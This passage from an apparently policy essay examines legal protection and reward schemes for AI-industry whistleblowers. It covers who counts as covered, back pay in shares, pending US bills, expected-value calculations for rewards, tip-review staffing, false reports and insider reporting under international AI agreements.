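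Outside assessors are also left out. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, so a METR researcher in Anthropic's offices is neither Anthropic's employee nor its contractor. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone a company has given access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. The wording of who is covered has mattered before. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower complaints under the law passed after the Enron scandal, many of them because the employee worked for a subsidiary rather than the listed company itself, and Congress had to amend the law.

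The bill's remedy for lost pay may also leave out most of what an AI engineer stands to lose. An engineer who earns $400,000 in salary and $1.5 million in shares a year, and who wins her case after two years, would receive $1.6 million in double back pay on her salary. If the court counted the shares too, she would receive $7.6 million. Courts have not settled whether shares that an employee has yet to earn count as pay, but adding one sentence to the bill could settle it.

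Congress has not passed the bill. Grassley tried to pass it in the Senate by unanimous consent in late September 2026, which a single objection can block, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In June, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-November the defence bill's future was also uncertain, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). If neither route succeeds before this Congress ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill.

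Another federal proposal could shrink the list of violations that Californian employees may report. A House package would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). California's general whistleblower law also covers violations of federal law, so employees would lose little if the new federal duties were as broad as the old state ones. If the federal duties were weaker, some dangerous conduct would become lawful, and employees could no longer report it as a violation.

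### Whether rewards would work

None of these laws pays people to report. Beri and Baker recommend giving AI whistleblowers a share of any penalty, as the SEC does. They suggest a higher share than the SEC's 10% to 30%, because AI employees may give up lucrative careers and face a close-knit industry where everyone will know what they did.

A reward set as a percentage of the penalty is worth little when the penalty is small. Suppose an engineer thinks reporting has a 50% chance of costing her $2 million in future earnings, an expected loss of $1 million, and a 25% chance of leading to a penalty. The table shows her expected reward if the company pays the maximum fine. The European figure is hypothetical, since the EU offers no reward, and assumes a turnover of €10 billion.

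| Maximum fine | Expected reward at 10% | Expected reward at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million, California | $25,000 | $75,000 |
| $3 million, New York, repeat violation | $75,000 | $225,000 |
| €300 million, EU | €7.5 million | €22.5 million |

To cover her expected loss, the fine would have to be at least $13 million at the 30% rate and $40 million at the 10% rate. In California, no percentage would be enough, because even the whole of the maximum $1 million fine would be worth only $250,000 to her in advance. If California copied the SEC's rules exactly, a single violation of SB 53 could never earn her a reward, because the SEC pays rewards only when penalties exceed $1 million.

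Beri and Baker recognise that the scheme depends on penalties large enough to outweigh what a company gains by breaking the law. Until a legislature raises those penalties, a fund that replaced lost pay would do more for the engineer, because it would not depend on the size of the fine. It would also help people who report dangers that are legal and so lead to no fine. Most of the 30 whistleblowers came forward with no prospect of payment, so the fund may not need to cover the whole loss to persuade people who already want to speak.

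### Advice, and someone to read the tips

An engineer who is unsure whether she has seen a violation may need advice more than money. Beri and Baker suggest creating a body to tell potential whistleblowers whether they have reasonable cause to believe a rule has been broken. They also point to the strain of whistleblowing. In a study of 26 whistleblowers in the pharmaceutical industry, half reported stress-related health problems such as panic attacks and insomnia.

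The advice should probably come from outside the enforcement office. An official who hears that a developer skipped a test can hardly forget it if the caller then decides not to report. A lawyer can keep the conversation confidential, and federal law already allows people to show a lawyer trade secrets when they suspect a violation. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, the non-profit that Koch founded, gives AI insiders some guidance, and a government could pay independent lawyers to do the same.

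Agencies also need enough staff to read the tips they receive. The SEC received about 24,980 in its 2024 financial year, and critics say a team of only 30 to 50 people reviews them. Each person would then have about 500 to 830 tips a year, or roughly two to four hours for each one. The earlier calculation of detection rates showed that outsiders add much less when officials cannot follow up on their reports.

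An AI office would have an easier task. Suppose the large developers employ 20,000 people and one in 200 sends a tip each year. Spending 20 hours on each of the 100 tips would take 2,000 hours. If the public also sent 5,000 complaints, mostly minor ones about chatbots, spending 15 minutes on each would add 1,250 hours. Two officials could handle this work, although they would need technical colleagues to consult when a tip looked serious.

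### False reports, leaked secrets and lost trust

Rewards and protection will attract some false reports. These waste officials' time, but they weaken the law only if officials punish innocent companies because of them. Suppose a developer would gain $10 million by breaking a rule, and violators have a 50% chance of a $30 million penalty. The expected penalty is $15 million, so the developer does better by complying. If false reports led to the same penalty for one in five innocent companies, a company that complied would expect to lose $6 million. Breaking the rule would then add only $9 million to its expected penalties, less than the $10 million it would gain. Officials therefore need to check tips properly before they punish anyone, which is another reason to hire people who can read a test log.

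Companies also worry that whistleblowers will expose their secrets, and the public has reason to worry too. LawAI points out that a law protecting every disclosure about a frontier model would let a developer hire a rival's engineer and receive stolen designs as "whistleblowing". Publishing details of a dangerous ability could help criminals reproduce it. Legislators can avoid most of these risks by protecting confidential reports to officials who know how to store them safely.

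A strict rule of that kind could also leave an employee with no one to tell but a regulator as hostile as BaFin was to Wirecard's critics. Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure when other reports have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent. This seems a reasonable compromise, as long as the protection covers revealing that a danger exists and not publishing instructions for recreating it.

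The loss of trust inside companies is harder to prevent. OpenAI wrote after the dismissals that it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust". That concern is reasonable, because researchers who expect a colleague to pass on every half-formed worry may stop writing their worries down, and then neither managers nor inspectors could find them. But half of the whistleblowers in the 30 cases went to their own organisation first, as did two employees at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in. A company that investigates such reports and tells the employee what it found gives its staff less reason to report outside the company.

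### Insiders and international agreements

If governments agree to limit AI development, each will have a reason to cheat, because it could get ahead while the others hold back. Beri and Baker suggest that an international whistleblower programme could make cheating less attractive by increasing the chance of discovery.

Insiders are much more likely to reveal a large hidden project than a small breach, because more people know about it. Suppose a government secretly trains a forbidden model with the help of 200 engineers, and each has a one in 200 chance of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports is 63%. If only five people knew, it would be about 2.5%. This calculation is optimistic, though, because a government that frightens one engineer will probably frighten them all. If each engineer's chance of reporting falls to one in 1,000,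 the chance that anyone reports the large project drops to 18%.

These engineers could face prison or worse, and their own country's courts and company hotlines would be no use to them. They would need an encrypted channel run by an international body or a foreign government, and a safe place to go afterwards. Beri and Baker recommend an anonymous online platform, strong protection for the office's files, and S visas, which the United States grants to foreigners who help with criminal investigations. Protecting the files deserves the most money, because a government that broke into them would learn who had reported it. The participating countries could also let inspectors interview engineers in private, choosing them at random so that an interview would not mark anyone as an informer.

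Governments may also invent informants to embarrass a rival or to learn its secrets under cover of an inspection. As at Natanz, an informant's claim would prove little until inspectors had checked it on site. An AI agreement would therefore need to let inspectors into the data centre named by the informant before anyone could erase the logs.
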